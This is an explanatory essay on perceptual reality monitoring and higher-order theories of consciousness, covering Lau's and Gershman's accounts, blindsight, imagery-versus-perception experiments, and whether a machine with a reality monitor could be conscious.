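# Higher-order and perceptual reality monitoring theories of consciousness: what would building them in AI show?

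## Lau's theory of a mechanism that tells perception from noise

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau set out perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) in his book *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022). According to PRM, a perception is conscious when a mechanism in the brain marks it as a reliable signal from the world. Because the mechanism performs a computation, engineers could build it into a machine. This raises the questions of whether that machine would be conscious and whether building it would show if the theory is true.

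In the narrow sense used here, a state is conscious (philosophers also write "phenomenally conscious") if there is something it is like to be in it. Tasting coffee is conscious in this sense, while the small muscular corrections that keep a person upright mostly happen without any experience.

### The higher-order approach

Higher-order theories, including PRM, rest on a distinction between two kinds of representation. A first-order representation stands for something in the world, such as a red dot. A higher-order representation stands for another mental state, and its content is something like "I am seeing a red dot".

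In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, the philosopher Matthias Michel gives a short argument for higher-order theories. If I am totally unaware of perceiving an apple, I do not consciously perceive it, so conscious perception requires awareness of perceiving. A promising account of that awareness is that I represent myself as perceiving the apple. If that account is right, conscious perception needs a higher-order representation as well as the first-order one.

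The first step is a version of the transitivity principle, which Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019) present as common sense in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* reports that some philosophers disagree, because they think people can have experiences they are not aware of. An objection to the last step is that my awareness of a rock does not make the rock conscious, so it is unclear why my awareness of a perception should make the perception conscious. Higher-order theorists reply that a rock is not a mental state, so it could not become conscious in this way. This answers the counterexample but does not explain how representing a state could make it feel like something.

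An older objection, that each higher-order state would need another one above it, is easier to answer. The higher-order state can itself be unconscious, so it does not need a further state.

### Why a brain would need a monitor

Sensory neurons fire for many reasons besides the presence of what they represent. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, at rates as high as a real face produces. When someone memorises five objects and their positions, then spends ten seconds with nothing to look at, a researcher can still decode the objects from activity in visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can activate its representation before it appears, and imagining one uses much of the same machinery as seeing it.

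The person should not come to believe that the thing is there in any of these cases. Michel concludes that similar neural signals must sometimes have different effects on thought, and that the brain therefore needs a gateway between perception and cognition, called the reality monitor. Lau and Michel also call it the discriminator, after a component of the machine-learning systems that inspired the theory.

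The argument makes a good case that something has to sort the signals, but a weaker case that it must be the monitor PRM describes. Phillips and Brown, reviewing *In Consciousness We Trust* in 2022, point out that animals without a prefrontal cortex, where Lau locates the monitor, presumably have just as much noise in their senses and still find their way around. If they filter it some other way, it is unclear whether that filter also produces consciousness and, if it doesn't, why humans use a monitor.

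### How the monitor works

Some signals never reach the monitor, either because they are too weak or too brief or because they have no route to it. For instance, the monitor gets no direct input from the cells that carry signals out of the retina. Signals that do arrive come from outside the brain or from within it. Those from within are either random noise or "top-down" activity that other parts of the brain trigger.

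The monitor probably combines several cues to sort signals. Michel thinks the most important is the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far current activity rises above the usual level of noise. This requires an estimate of the noise, and Michel thinks the monitor more plausibly relies on a standing assumption than measures noise from moment to moment. Another cue is control, since activity that changes with one's intentions is more likely to be self-generated. This cue isn't fully reliable, because moving one's eyes also changes what one sees. Predictability also helps, because signals that arise involuntarily inside the brain tend to be less predictable than signals from the world.

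If this is right, an experimenter should be able to make the monitor misclassify a real stimulus as noise by making the stimulus behave like a fault in the eye. A tiny projector mounted on a contact lens can hold an image still on the retina as the eye moves. Images of external objects hardly ever stay still like this, and the projected image usually fades from sight. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc vanishes while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it, possibly because a spot that stays still against a moving background resembles a blind spot. Both effects fit PRM, but they would also fit almost any theory on which the visual system discards suspect signals, so they are better evidence for the filter than for its link to consciousness.

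The monitor outputs a pointer and an assessment of how reliably the signal it points to reflects the world. In computer science, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address where information is stored without copying the information. If a representation of a red dot is stored at address 101, the monitor's output amounts to either "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This output counts as a higher-order representation because it is about a first-order state, although it does not itself encode the dot's color or shape.

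The system that forms beliefs receives the output, follows the pointer to its address and finds the representation of a red dot there. This strongly disposes the person to believe they are seeing a red dot, even if they know there isn't one. Similarly, someone who knows how a conjuring trick works still feels inclined to believe what it seems to show. Lau calls this pull of a conscious perception towards belief "assertoric force". Michel thinks it also explains why nobody can reason a headache away.

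In Lau's theory, a perception is conscious if and only if the monitor automatically sends the belief system a pointer to it. In a passage from the book reproduced in Closer To Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau stresses that the higher-order representation is "not a thought" that anyone has to work out, and that further processing may follow from the experience but is not part of it. The theory describes consciousness as "the mechanistic interface right between perception and cognition".

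The account is least settled for signals that the monitor judges to be internal. A deliberately imagined face and the trace of a memorised object in visual cortex are both internal, but the face is usually conscious and the trace may not be. Phillips and Brown note that the monitor would have to sort internal activity into memory, imagination and so on, and that Lau leaves open whether a single decision in a single system does all of this. They also find it unclear whether the monitor tags single neurons, whole populations, or a whole level of visual processing. In *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, Peters questions a version of the decision rule by Stephen Fleming and Michel that appears to let only one representation at a time be labelled "real".

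PRM is a theory of which states are conscious. To explain why those states feel as they do, Lau and Michel add the philosopher David Rosenthal's quality space theory. It holds that red and green look different because a person can tell them apart, not the other way round. Each colour has a position in a space where distance measures how easily the person can tell it from every other colour. Red's position determines what it is like to see red. Pointers suit this idea because similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons in sensory cortex. The addresses of these groups are therefore close together, so a monitor that handles the addresses also has some information about the similarities without computing them separately.

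### How PRM differs from its rivals

Rosenthal also devised the best-known higher-order theory. On his view, a state is conscious when it causes a thought that one is in that state, and this thought is usually unconscious itself. Such thoughts need concepts, and they redescribe the first-order state. Critics object that a person looking down on a city from a high window would need an enormous number of them. Inner-sense theories, which posit a kind of perception directed at one's own perceptions, face a similar objection that the inner scanner would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system it scans. A pointer avoids much of this complexity because it refers to a rich state without reproducing it. Brown and colleagues accordingly describe PRM's higher-order states as "mere indexes".

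The first-order state also matters more on PRM than on Rosenthal's theory. Rosenthal appears to allow that the right higher-order thought is enough for an experience of red, even without a first-order perception of red. In the abstract of a talk, *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Lau places PRM among inner-sense theories and holds that the nature of first-order representations helps determine what an experience is like.

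Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to systems for attention, memory, planning and report. Broadcasting passes on the same signal without adding a representation of it, so Brown and colleagues class the theory as first-order. Lau holds instead that consciousness makes broadcast easier. He argues that the brain can do a good deal of sophisticated work without awareness, such as preparing for a task or holding items in working memory, though he concedes that most of the experiments do not show that awareness was completely absent.

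Other theorists place consciousness in the sensory areas. Lau's main evidence against them is that when each eye receives a different picture, experience alternates between the two, yet according to Lau early sensory activity remains equally strong for both. Phillips and Brown answer that this is evidence only against the view that all activity in primary visual cortex is conscious. A defender of sensory theories can restrict that view to activity that loops back from later visual areas to earlier ones.

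PRM falls between these two camps because it requires both sensory activity and a modest contribution from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Michel cites recordings in which lateral prefrontal activity differs depending on whether an animal is perceiving an item or holding it in memory. But damage to the prefrontal cortex does not abolish the experience of colour and shape, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas damage to particular visual areas can cause outright blindness. The dispute is unresolved, but PRM makes the fairly specific prediction that activity in a region that stores pointers should indicate whether a person is conscious of a stimulus, though not necessarily which stimulus it is.

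### Blindsight

Lau treats blindsight as a test for every theory of consciousness. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well about what is there. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of this cortex in the left hemisphere after a road accident at the age of eight. GY denies seeing most things on the right, but in some experiments has judged the direction of their movement almost perfectly.

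PRM's explanation is that the monitor keeps using an outdated estimate of noise. In a hypothetical example, sensory activity averages 2 when there is only noise and 4 when there is a stimulus, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the monitor accepts anything above 3. Damage then lowers both averages by 1.5, but the threshold stays at 3.

| | Before damage | After damage |
|---|---|---|
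| Average activity, noise alone | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average activity, stimulus present | 4 | 2.5 |
| Monitor's threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Stimuli accepted | 84% | 31% |
| Noise accepted | 16% | under 1% |
| Separation, in standard deviations | 2 | 2 |
| Correct when choosing between two intervals | 92% | 92% |

In the last row's task, a stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the person has to pick which. Picking the interval with more activity requires no threshold, so performance depends only on how far apart signal and noise lie, which the damage has not changed. But the monitor now rejects more than two thirds of real stimuli. It sends out no pointer for them, and the person guesses well while sincerely reporting that nothing was there. A threshold of 1.5 would restore the original acceptance rates, but the monitor has not learned it.

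Conversely, if activity in visual cortex rises and the threshold does not, the monitor should treat too much of that activity as perception. Michel points to findings that people report more stimuli that are not there, and feel more confident, when their visual neurons are more excitable. Michel also cites an experiment in which adding noise to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident.

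Ian Phillips, one of the two reviewers of Lau's book, argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that blindsight patients do see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing. His account also uses a high threshold and fits the table equally well, but his threshold governs what patients are willing to report, whereas Lau's governs what they experience. Because both accounts fit patients who guess well but deny seeing, that evidence can't show which is right. *Deflating inflation* makes a related objection, that an earlier paper by Yoshiaki Ko and Lau takes for granted that detection thresholds and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience.

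Lau puts some weight on a task in which a striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of GY's blind field, and GY had to name the opposite position. GY tended to name the real position instead, as if the information were guiding the answer without being available for deliberate use. Phillips and Brown reply that weak awareness and cautious reporting could be involved here too. The review *The nature of blindsight* reports that patients are more sensitive when they choose between alternatives than when they say whether anything is present, even after the appropriate mathematical correction. A fixed threshold, whether high or low, would leave sensitivity equal in the two tasks, and the review interprets the gap as a sign of unconscious vision. But a threshold that varied from trial to trial would also produce the gap, and Phillips argues that blindsight patients' thresholds do vary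 in this way for stationary stimuli.

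## Gershman's adversarial account of the brain and its link to Lau's theory

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) inspired PRM. In these machine-learning systems, one network produces fake data and another, the discriminator, learns to detect it. Michel cites work on GANs by the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman, who proposed in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) that the brain learns to perceive much as a GAN learns to make pictures, and that people experience whatever the brain's discriminator classifies as real.

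### How a GAN learns

Lau explained GANs with pictures of cats in an essay that Big Think republished as *The consciousness battle*. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures. The other, the discriminator, receives these pictures mixed with photographs of real cats, and outputs the probability that each one is real.

Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator's connections so that it gives higher probabilities to real cats and lower ones to fakes. The next adjusts the generator's connections to raise the discriminator's probabilities for the fakes. Early fakes look like static and are easy to detect. As the fakes improve, the discriminator must rely on subtler differences, and the generator's next adjustments reduce those differences too. The generator never receives a real photograph, so everything it learns about cats comes from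 the discriminator's output.

The original GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, only produced data. Gershman uses a later variant, adversarially learned inference, which also works backwards from data to causes. It suits a theory of the brain because many neuroscientists think of perception as inference. The eye supplies data, such as a dark patch, and the brain works out a hidden cause, such as a shadow.

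Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible cause of a scene, but applying it exactly means summing probabilities over all the possible causes, and a realistic scene has too many. Some approximations draw many samples, which can be very slow. Others replace the true probabilities with a simpler distribution, which usually introduces errors. Most approximations also need a model that can calculate how probable any scene is. Adversarial learning only needs a model that can produce examples, so the model can be more complex.

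### The mathematics of the variant

An inference pathway starts from real sensory data, x, and infers their hidden causes, z. An imagining pathway starts from randomly chosen causes and produces the data they would lead to. Both yield pairs (x, z), and the discriminator classifies each pair by the pathway it came from.

Write q for the probability of a pair under the inference pathway and p for its probability under the imagining pathway. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the inference pathway, and therefore contains real data. Training uses a single quantity:

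V = E_q[log D(x, z)] + E_p[log(1 − D(x, z))]

E_q is the average over pairs from the inference pathway, and E_p is the average over pairs from the imagining pathway. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V, which pushes D towards 1 for real data and towards 0 for imagined data. Training also adjusts both pathways to lower V, which makes their pairs harder to tell apart.

Any one pair contributes q log D + p log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression, q/D − p/(1 − D), is zero when D takes its best possible value:

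D* = q / (q + p)

In a hypothetical example, the data are a dark patch and the cause is a shadow. Early in training, the inference pathway attributes most dark patches to shadows, while the imagining pathway rarely generates a shadow.

| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real data containing a dark patch | 10% | 10% |
| Dark patches attributed to a shadow | 80% | 50% |
| q (the product of the two rows above) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
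| Imagined scenes containing a shadow | 4% | 10% |
| Imagined shadows that produce a dark patch | 50% | 50% |
| p (the product of the two rows above) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| D* | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At first, the best discriminator is 80% confident that a dark patch paired with a shadow contains real data, but by the end it can only guess. If q equals p for every pair, imagined data are as varied and as common as real data, and the inference pathway assigns to data the same causes that the imagining pathway would have used to produce them. The system has then learned both a model of the world and a way of interpreting its input.

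### What Gershman's account explains

Gershman uses an example from Ramachandran and Hirstein to show that confidence in a guess is not enough to make it feel like seeing. Someone looking at bathroom wallpaper seems to see it in detail even at the edge of vision, where eyesight is poor. They are also sure that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but they don't seem to see it there.

Gershman proposes that perceptual experience consists of content that the discriminator classifies as real. He claims, but does not derive, that simulated input is realistic enough to pass at the edge of vision but not in the space behind the head. A possible reason, given the model, is that real visual data never include anything from behind the head, so a discriminator would easily learn to reject such input.

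The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that the brain labels a surface as "more of the same" without filling it in. Gershman replies that early visual areas do fill in missing regions, but that neither labelling nor filling in explains why the result seems real. Alva Noë and colleagues hold that people don't experience detail at the edge of vision and only know that they could get it by moving their eyes. Gershman objects that people are overconfident about how much they see there, which would be odd if they only knew that they could look. His objection assumes that confidence is a guide to experience, an assumption that critics of Lau's account of blindsight dispute.

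Ordinary imagery is as much a problem for Gershman's account as it is for PRM. A deliberately imagined face is conscious without seeming real, so the discriminator's classification of a signal as real can at most distinguish seeing from imagining, not conscious states from unconscious ones.

Gershman maps the inference and imagining pathways onto the connections that run up and down the visual hierarchy at the back of the brain, and the discriminator onto the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. On this account, delusions arise when a faulty generator produces abnormal content and a faulty discriminator accepts it.

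In the Capgras delusion, for example, patients believe that impostors have replaced their relatives. One explanation is that familiar faces no longer trigger the usual bodily response. But some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also lack this response and don't have the delusion, which suggests that a second fault is necessary. Gershman prefers this two-fault explanation to theories that blame noise in the brain's prediction errors, because the noise would have to be very large to produce such a specific belief, and because some studies find no more internal noise in people with schizophrenia than in others. Still, his account attributes the strange content to a "faulty generator" without explaining why that content is about impostors.

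Gershman calls his discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative" and leaves open what learning rule real neurons could use. He claims only "some resonance" with higher-order theories, in that the discriminator represents whether lower-level perceptual states are real or imagined. He doesn't claim that GANs are conscious.

### How far the analogy goes

In Michel's version of PRM, sensory systems act as generators, but they no longer compete with the discriminator. PRM does not require the monitor's output to train the sensory systems, or the sensory systems to get better at passing the monitor's test.

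PRM is better off without adversarial training, because a perfect generator would leave the monitor useless. Gershman notes that the discriminator is at chance once the generator is perfect, which is the aim of the training. If D* is 0.5 for every pair, real and imagined dark patches get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. On any theory in which the discriminator marks what is real, someone whose brain had finished learning would then have to experience either all of their imagery as real or none of their perceptions as real.

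One reply is that the brain never finishes its adversarial training. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, explain that imagery usually produces weaker and less precise activity in early visual areas than seeing does. Imagery starts in higher areas, where each cell responds to a large part of the visual field, so the signals they send down lack fine detail. The discriminator would therefore always have a difference to detect, but only because the generator has a limitation that adversarial training works to remove. Another reply is that the monitor also receives information a GAN's discriminator lacks, such as a signal that the person is trying to imagine something. This could keep the monitor useful, but it makes the brain less like a GAN.

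Training a discriminator also requires a record of which samples are fake. In engineered systems, the program keeps this record by tracking where each sample came from. If the brain had an equally good record, it could use it directly and would not need a monitor. The problem is smaller if the brain compares waking with dreaming, since being asleep would identify the fakes. PRM's monitor, however, has to distinguish imagination from perception in people who are awake and looking around.

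Gershman's discriminator and PRM's monitor also work at different times and on different material. Engineers often discard a GAN's discriminator after training because they only want the generated images, whereas PRM's monitor has to keep judging sensory activity for as long as the person perceives. Gershman's discriminator judges pairs of data and causes from two sources, while PRM's monitor judges the sensory activity itself and has to recognise random noise as well as imagination.

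A brain also doesn't need adversarial learning to have a use for a monitor, since imagining and seeing share much of their machinery. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains this sharing with the example of someone imagining whether a couch will fit through a door. With a separate system for imagination, the person would never confuse the imagined couch with a real one, but that system would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned about how objects move. Copying only the image of the couch would not help, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, and a monitor could distinguish imagining from seeing without training a generator.

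### Evidence for a monitor in the brain

An experiment supporting Gershman's account in particular would have to show that a discriminator's output trains the sensory pathways. Most of the human evidence is instead about how people tell imagery from perception at a given moment, which helps show whether the brain has a monitor of any kind.

In their 2022 review, Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no single cue is enough to distinguish perception from imagery. Some people have extremely vivid imagery but still know it is imagery. Intrusive images arise without deliberate control, yet people rarely mistake them for real. Like Michel, Dijkstra and colleagues therefore favour a monitor that combines cues, and they treat Gershman's and Lau's accounts as complementary versions of this idea.

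The review favours the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, as Gershman does. The size of a fold in this region varies with how well healthy people perform on reality-monitoring tasks, and the fold's shape differs between people with schizophrenia who hallucinate and those who don't. But much of this work tests people's memory of whether they saw or imagined something, and the link between the fold and hallucinations may not extend to people without a diagnosis. More direct evidence comes from a perceptual detection task, during which people who hallucinate in daily life, with or without a psychiatric diagnosis, were less likely to engage the region.

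In a 1910 experiment on perception, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of them took the pictures for their own imagery. Later researchers struggled to repeat the effect, perhaps because participants who suspect real pictures may appear start looking for them.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one critical trial. In an online experiment, participants imagined a striped pattern while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared until it was just about detectable. Its stripes ran either in the imagined direction or at right angles to it. Participants then said whether they had seen a real pattern or only imagined one.

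If the brain discounts whatever it intends to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a pattern should seem real less often when it matches what people are imagining. If imagery and perception add up to a single signal, it should seem real more often. Among 272 participants, 41% judged the matching pattern real and 25% judged the other pattern real. Those who judged the matching pattern real also rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on average, against 2.16). In a second experiment with 339 people, no real pattern appeared. Participants who wrongly thought there had been one again reported more vivid imagery (2.8 against 2.29).

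Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that people judge something real when the combined signal crosses a "reality threshold". This threshold resembles the one in Lau's explanation of blindsight, and the finding supports some form of reality monitor. It isn't evidence for adversarial learning, because one trial per person can't show a discriminator training anything. The finding is also only loosely connected to consciousness. Participants rated how vivid their imagery was even when they judged it imaginary, so the threshold separates two kinds of conscious experience rather than conscious from unconscious states.

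Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues then used brain scans to look for the combined signal in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes how participants imagined stripes sloping left or right while looking for faint stripes in visual static. Real stripes appeared on half the trials. Participants were more likely to report stripes that matched the ones they were imagining, even when the screen showed none.

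Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a mid-level visual area near the temples, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception. Its fluctuations from trial to trial predicted when participants would confuse the two. The researchers think the anterior insula then applies a threshold to this signal to make a yes-or-no decision. Scans alone can't show that fusiform activity causes the judgement, and Dijkstra plans to test this by stimulating the area.

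Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the fusiform signals as "monitored by higher brain regions", which is how a proponent of PRM would interpret them. But the anterior insula is not the region that Gershman and the 2022 review picked out, and the visual areas may already contain enough information to tell perception from imagery. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss single-cell recordings from the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus. About 40% of the cells were shared between imagery and perception, yet a computer could tell perceived from imagined objects using only a small number of cells. This doesn't show that the brain reads the information there, but it weakens the argument that only a separate higher-level monitor could tell the two apart.

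The results also leave open what kind of signal the monitor uses. PRM proposes a dedicated signal for reality, whereas in Fleming's rival higher-order theory the monitor relies mainly on how vivid the representation is. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, are developing a way to decide between them. Using two public sets of brain scans, they statistically aligned activity during perception with activity during imagination. They looked for regions where the alignment made the two states more similar without making it easier to decode which object was involved. Such a region might register whether something is real regardless of what it is. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex, but have not yet tested whether the signal is independent of vividness.

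Another open question is whether the monitor shares its machinery with metacognition, the ability to assess one's own mental states, as the 2022 review suggests. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) added confidence ratings to a detection task in which people sometimes mistake imagery for perception, and found that the ratings did not separate the two. This counts against a close link between reality monitoring and the confidence people report, but it is compatible with PRM if the monitor works automatically and people have little insight into its errors.

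The most specific proposal for an adversarial process in the brain puts the discriminator inside the sensory cortex. Interneurons, which connect only to nearby cells, could strengthen their connections with active neighbours while a person is awake and weaken them during dreams. They would then respond differently to activity from the senses and activity the brain generates itself, and could use this difference to train the cells around them. In simulations, this works well in networks with many internal loops but poorly in large networks, although switching rapidly between the two kinds of activity partly fixes this. The proposal doesn't require these interneurons to signal the source of the activity to the systems that form beliefs. The brain could therefore learn adversarially, as Gershman suggests, without the monitor that PRM requires.

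## Would a machine with a reality monitor be conscious?

Lau is a functionalist, meaning he thinks that whether a system is conscious depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. Phillips and Brown note that he calls this view "the very premise of cognitive neuroscience". If functionalism is true and PRM correctly identifies the processing that makes a perception conscious, a machine that does the same processing is conscious too. Lau and Michel accept this in principle. The dispute is about how much the machine would need besides a monitor, and whether the answer counts against the theory.

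### Machines that theorists have proposed

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of computation that people call conscious. One is global availability, which lets every part of a system use a piece of information. The other is self-monitoring, in which a system represents its own processing, for example by estimating how likely it is to be right.

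"What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" uses a car that is low on fuel to illustrate what global availability and self-monitoring would each add to a machine. In an ordinary car, the warning light comes on and nothing else changes, so the car drives past petrol stations that are on its GPS map. Global availability would let the navigation system use the fuel reading. Self-monitoring would give the car a record of its own abilities, including that it has a map that can find petrol stations.

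Dehaene and colleagues classify reality monitoring as a form of self-monitoring and suggest building it into a machine by adversarial learning, as in a GAN. If the machine also had global availability, it could use a perception for any purpose and would have an immediate sense that the perception reflected the world. It could report what it saw, and it could hallucinate if its monitor broke down. PRM does not require global availability, since Lau does not think consciousness requires global broadcast.

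The 2017 article claimed only that such a machine "would behave as though it were conscious". In a letter to the journal, Olivia Carter and colleagues objected that this avoided the real question of whether the machine would have experiences. They held that neither broadcasting information nor estimating one's own confidence is necessary or sufficient for experience. They added that many AI systems already do both, so anyone who took these capacities as strong evidence would have to call some existing machines conscious.

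In their reply, Dehaene and colleagues went further than before and proposed, as a working hypothesis, that experience is nothing but a combination of specific forms of processing, with reality monitoring as a crucial component. Their evidence was that both capacities are disrupted when human experience is impaired, as in psychosis or blindsight. But these findings come from brains that have much else in common, so they can't show that the two capacities would be enough for experience in a machine that lacked the rest.

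Michel describes a more modest machine, modelled on one in Lau's book: a robot with colour sensors, a monitor and a general system for forming beliefs. Noise sometimes activates the red sensor when nothing red is there. If the monitor wrongly classifies this activity as real, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that something red is present.

Someone then tells the robot that nothing red is there. The robot can accept this and reason from it, but the disposition remains because the monitor's output has not changed. The robot could report, "I still have the urge to believe that there's something red." If an engineer made the monitor unable to detect the red sensor's signals, the sensor would still respond to red objects, but the robot would form no perceptual beliefs about them.

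Now suppose that the red and blue sensors produce almost identical signals. The monitor sends a pointer to the same address for both colours, so the robot forms the same belief about each. Even if it learns that people use different words for the two surfaces, it can still report that they are the same to it. Its judgements of similarity depend on how its sensors respond and not on the physical properties of the surfaces. Michel thinks this goes some way towards giving it a subjective perspective.

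Michel calls this robot "as good as any other guess" at what a conscious artificial system would look like. Lau defends his own version by asking for a more plausible alternative, and suggests an inactive set of logic gates, brain tissue in a dish, or a simple network capable of global broadcast. This argument is weak because the best of several poor candidates may still be poor. The list also omits stronger candidates, such as the machine with both a monitor and global availability that Lau had helped to propose. The robot's reports add little, since a one-line program could print the same words, and any value they have as evidence depends on the mechanism that produces them.

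### The small network argument

A monitor can consist of only a few units. If its threshold were outdated, it would reproduce the blindsight pattern of good guesses and sincere-sounding denials of seeing anything, yet hardly anyone thinks a few units could have experiences.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, turn this problem into a general test. If a network of fewer than ten neurons meets a theory's conditions for consciousness, the theorist must either accept that the network is conscious or add another condition. The first option leads towards the view that nearly everything is conscious, and implies that a human brain may contain billions of separate conscious systems.

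Adding a suitable condition is also hard. Requiring a minimum size alone would not help, because a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one neuron. Requiring complexity would help little, because very small networks are highly complex by many definitions. Some other condition might work, but it could explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism does.

Doerig and colleagues combine this with the other systems argument, according to which a theory must specify which systems other than humans are conscious. Someone who ties consciousness to the thalamus, for instance, has to say whether an animal without one can be conscious. If another structure could serve the same function, the theorist has to say what that function is.

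Higher-order theories then face a dilemma. If a higher-order "thought" is a thought in the everyday sense, it is unclear which other systems have one. If it is just the second stage of any two-stage computation, the theories imply that every two-stage program is conscious. Doerig and colleagues accept that there are interpretations in between, and say that the theory needs a specific mechanism before anyone can tell how far either problem applies.

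Michel and Lau reply in *Higher-order theories do just fine* that PRM has such a mechanism. Its monitor has to distinguish activity that arises inside the system from activity that the world causes, and meaningful signals from noise. "Most importantly", it has to send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They also defend Rosenthal's theory by arguing that a higher-order thought needs concepts, which small networks probably lack, though they admit that this depends on what concepts are.

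The two sorting tasks do not exclude small networks, because in a simple enough environment one unit could compare a signal with a threshold and another could check it against the robot's own commands. Excluding small networks therefore depends almost entirely on the belief system.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2021) report in *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* that there is general agreement that a theory must cover both conscious and unconscious cases, but controversy over their other criteria. A theorist could therefore reject the small network argument as a test, but Michel and Lau accept it and claim that their theory passes.

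### Is the belief system an ad hoc addition?

Lau linked monitoring to belief before the objection was raised, predicting in 2019 that conscious perceptions would resist reasoning. Assertoric force, the pull of a perception towards belief, is a good reason to include a belief system. There can be such a pull only if the system can form beliefs, and it can survive contrary knowledge only if the system has other beliefs.

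Lau holds that whatever a person does with an experience is not part of the experience. If so, it seems odd that two robots with identical sensors and monitors could differ in consciousness just because only one of them sends its monitor's output to a reasoning system. A defender of perceptual reality monitoring theory can answer that the output means "this is real" only if the rest of the system treats it that way, so in the other robot it is a number with no meaning.

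But these reasons support a belief system of some kind, not a general one. A simple network could have one unit for the monitor's output, another for what the system has been told, and a third that combines the two. If the monitor's connection is strong and fixed, the third unit will lean towards "red" even when the second indicates that nothing red is there, which is a crude form of assertoric force.

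Michel and Lau could deny that the third unit has beliefs. On most philosophical accounts, a belief helps to guide action, and on the account that suits PRM, any belief can in principle be relevant to any other. This is a reasonable way to exclude a system of three units, but it doesn't settle how much reasoning is enough. Without an answer, PRM can't classify anything between three units and a human being.

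Doerig and colleagues' warning about extra ingredients also applies, since general reasoning is now the main reason for excluding small networks. A partial answer from PRM is that people with blindsight can reason normally but, on Lau's account, do not consciously see the stimulus, so general reasoning can't be what makes a particular perception conscious. The monitor explains why one of a person's perceptions is conscious and another is not, while general reasoning is a background condition.

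Human experiments cannot test whether consciousness depends on a background condition that every participant meets. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls this the "Problem of the Narrow Evidence Base". The crucial experiments involve humans and other vertebrates, so even if higher-order representation were necessary and sufficient for consciousness in them, applying the result to AI would be a large extrapolation. Machines might lack some further condition that all of these animals meet, or might be conscious in a different way.

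Lau and Michel could avoid calling a particular machine conscious by presenting PRM as a theory of human perception only. But PRM would then no longer answer the other systems argument.

### Simple robots and doubtful animals

Lau objects to global workspace theories partly because they imply "that very simple computer programs and robots may be conscious". Doerig and colleagues make a similar point with a network of two outer units connected to a small central hub, which would meet the theory's basic definition. Yet Lau thinks engineers could build relatively simple conscious robots, while he doubts that many animals are conscious. Phillips and Brown call this position unusual and ask how animals without the monitor Lau describes cope with noise in their senses.

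The best answer is that the robots are simple in a different way from a minimal global workspace, which has very few parts. Michel's robot perceives only colours, but it contains a complex general reasoning system. PRM also doesn't tie consciousness to overall sophistication, since an animal with much richer senses than the robot might filter noise early on without ever labelling a perception as real for a belief system.

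This answer removes the apparent contradiction, but it also weakens Lau's objection to his rivals. Global workspace theorists could equally require that the workspace serve a general reasoning system, and then the very simple programs would no longer count as conscious. As a functionalist, Lau also can't deny that an animal is conscious just because it has no prefrontal cortex, since another circuit might do the same job. He would have to show that no circuit does, and too little is known about how most species handle internal noise to settle that.

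### Would the hardware have to be nearly biological?

Michel and Lau answer "yes in principle" to the question of whether a system with a monitor and a belief system would be conscious. They think many people would accept that an AI system was conscious if it performed exactly like a human and was known to compute the same functions using the same algorithms. But it would have to do all this in real time, and not every material can perform every function. An efficient monitor, together with the right sensory dynamics and a general reasoning system, might need hardware so similar to a brain that it "would essentially be biological". Michel and Lau therefore do not insist that conscious AI is possible.

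Michel and Lau's claim is a prediction about engineering. It differs from biological naturalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines as the claim that consciousness needs a living substrate. Under Michel and Lau's theory, an ordinary computer that performed the right functions fast enough would be conscious.

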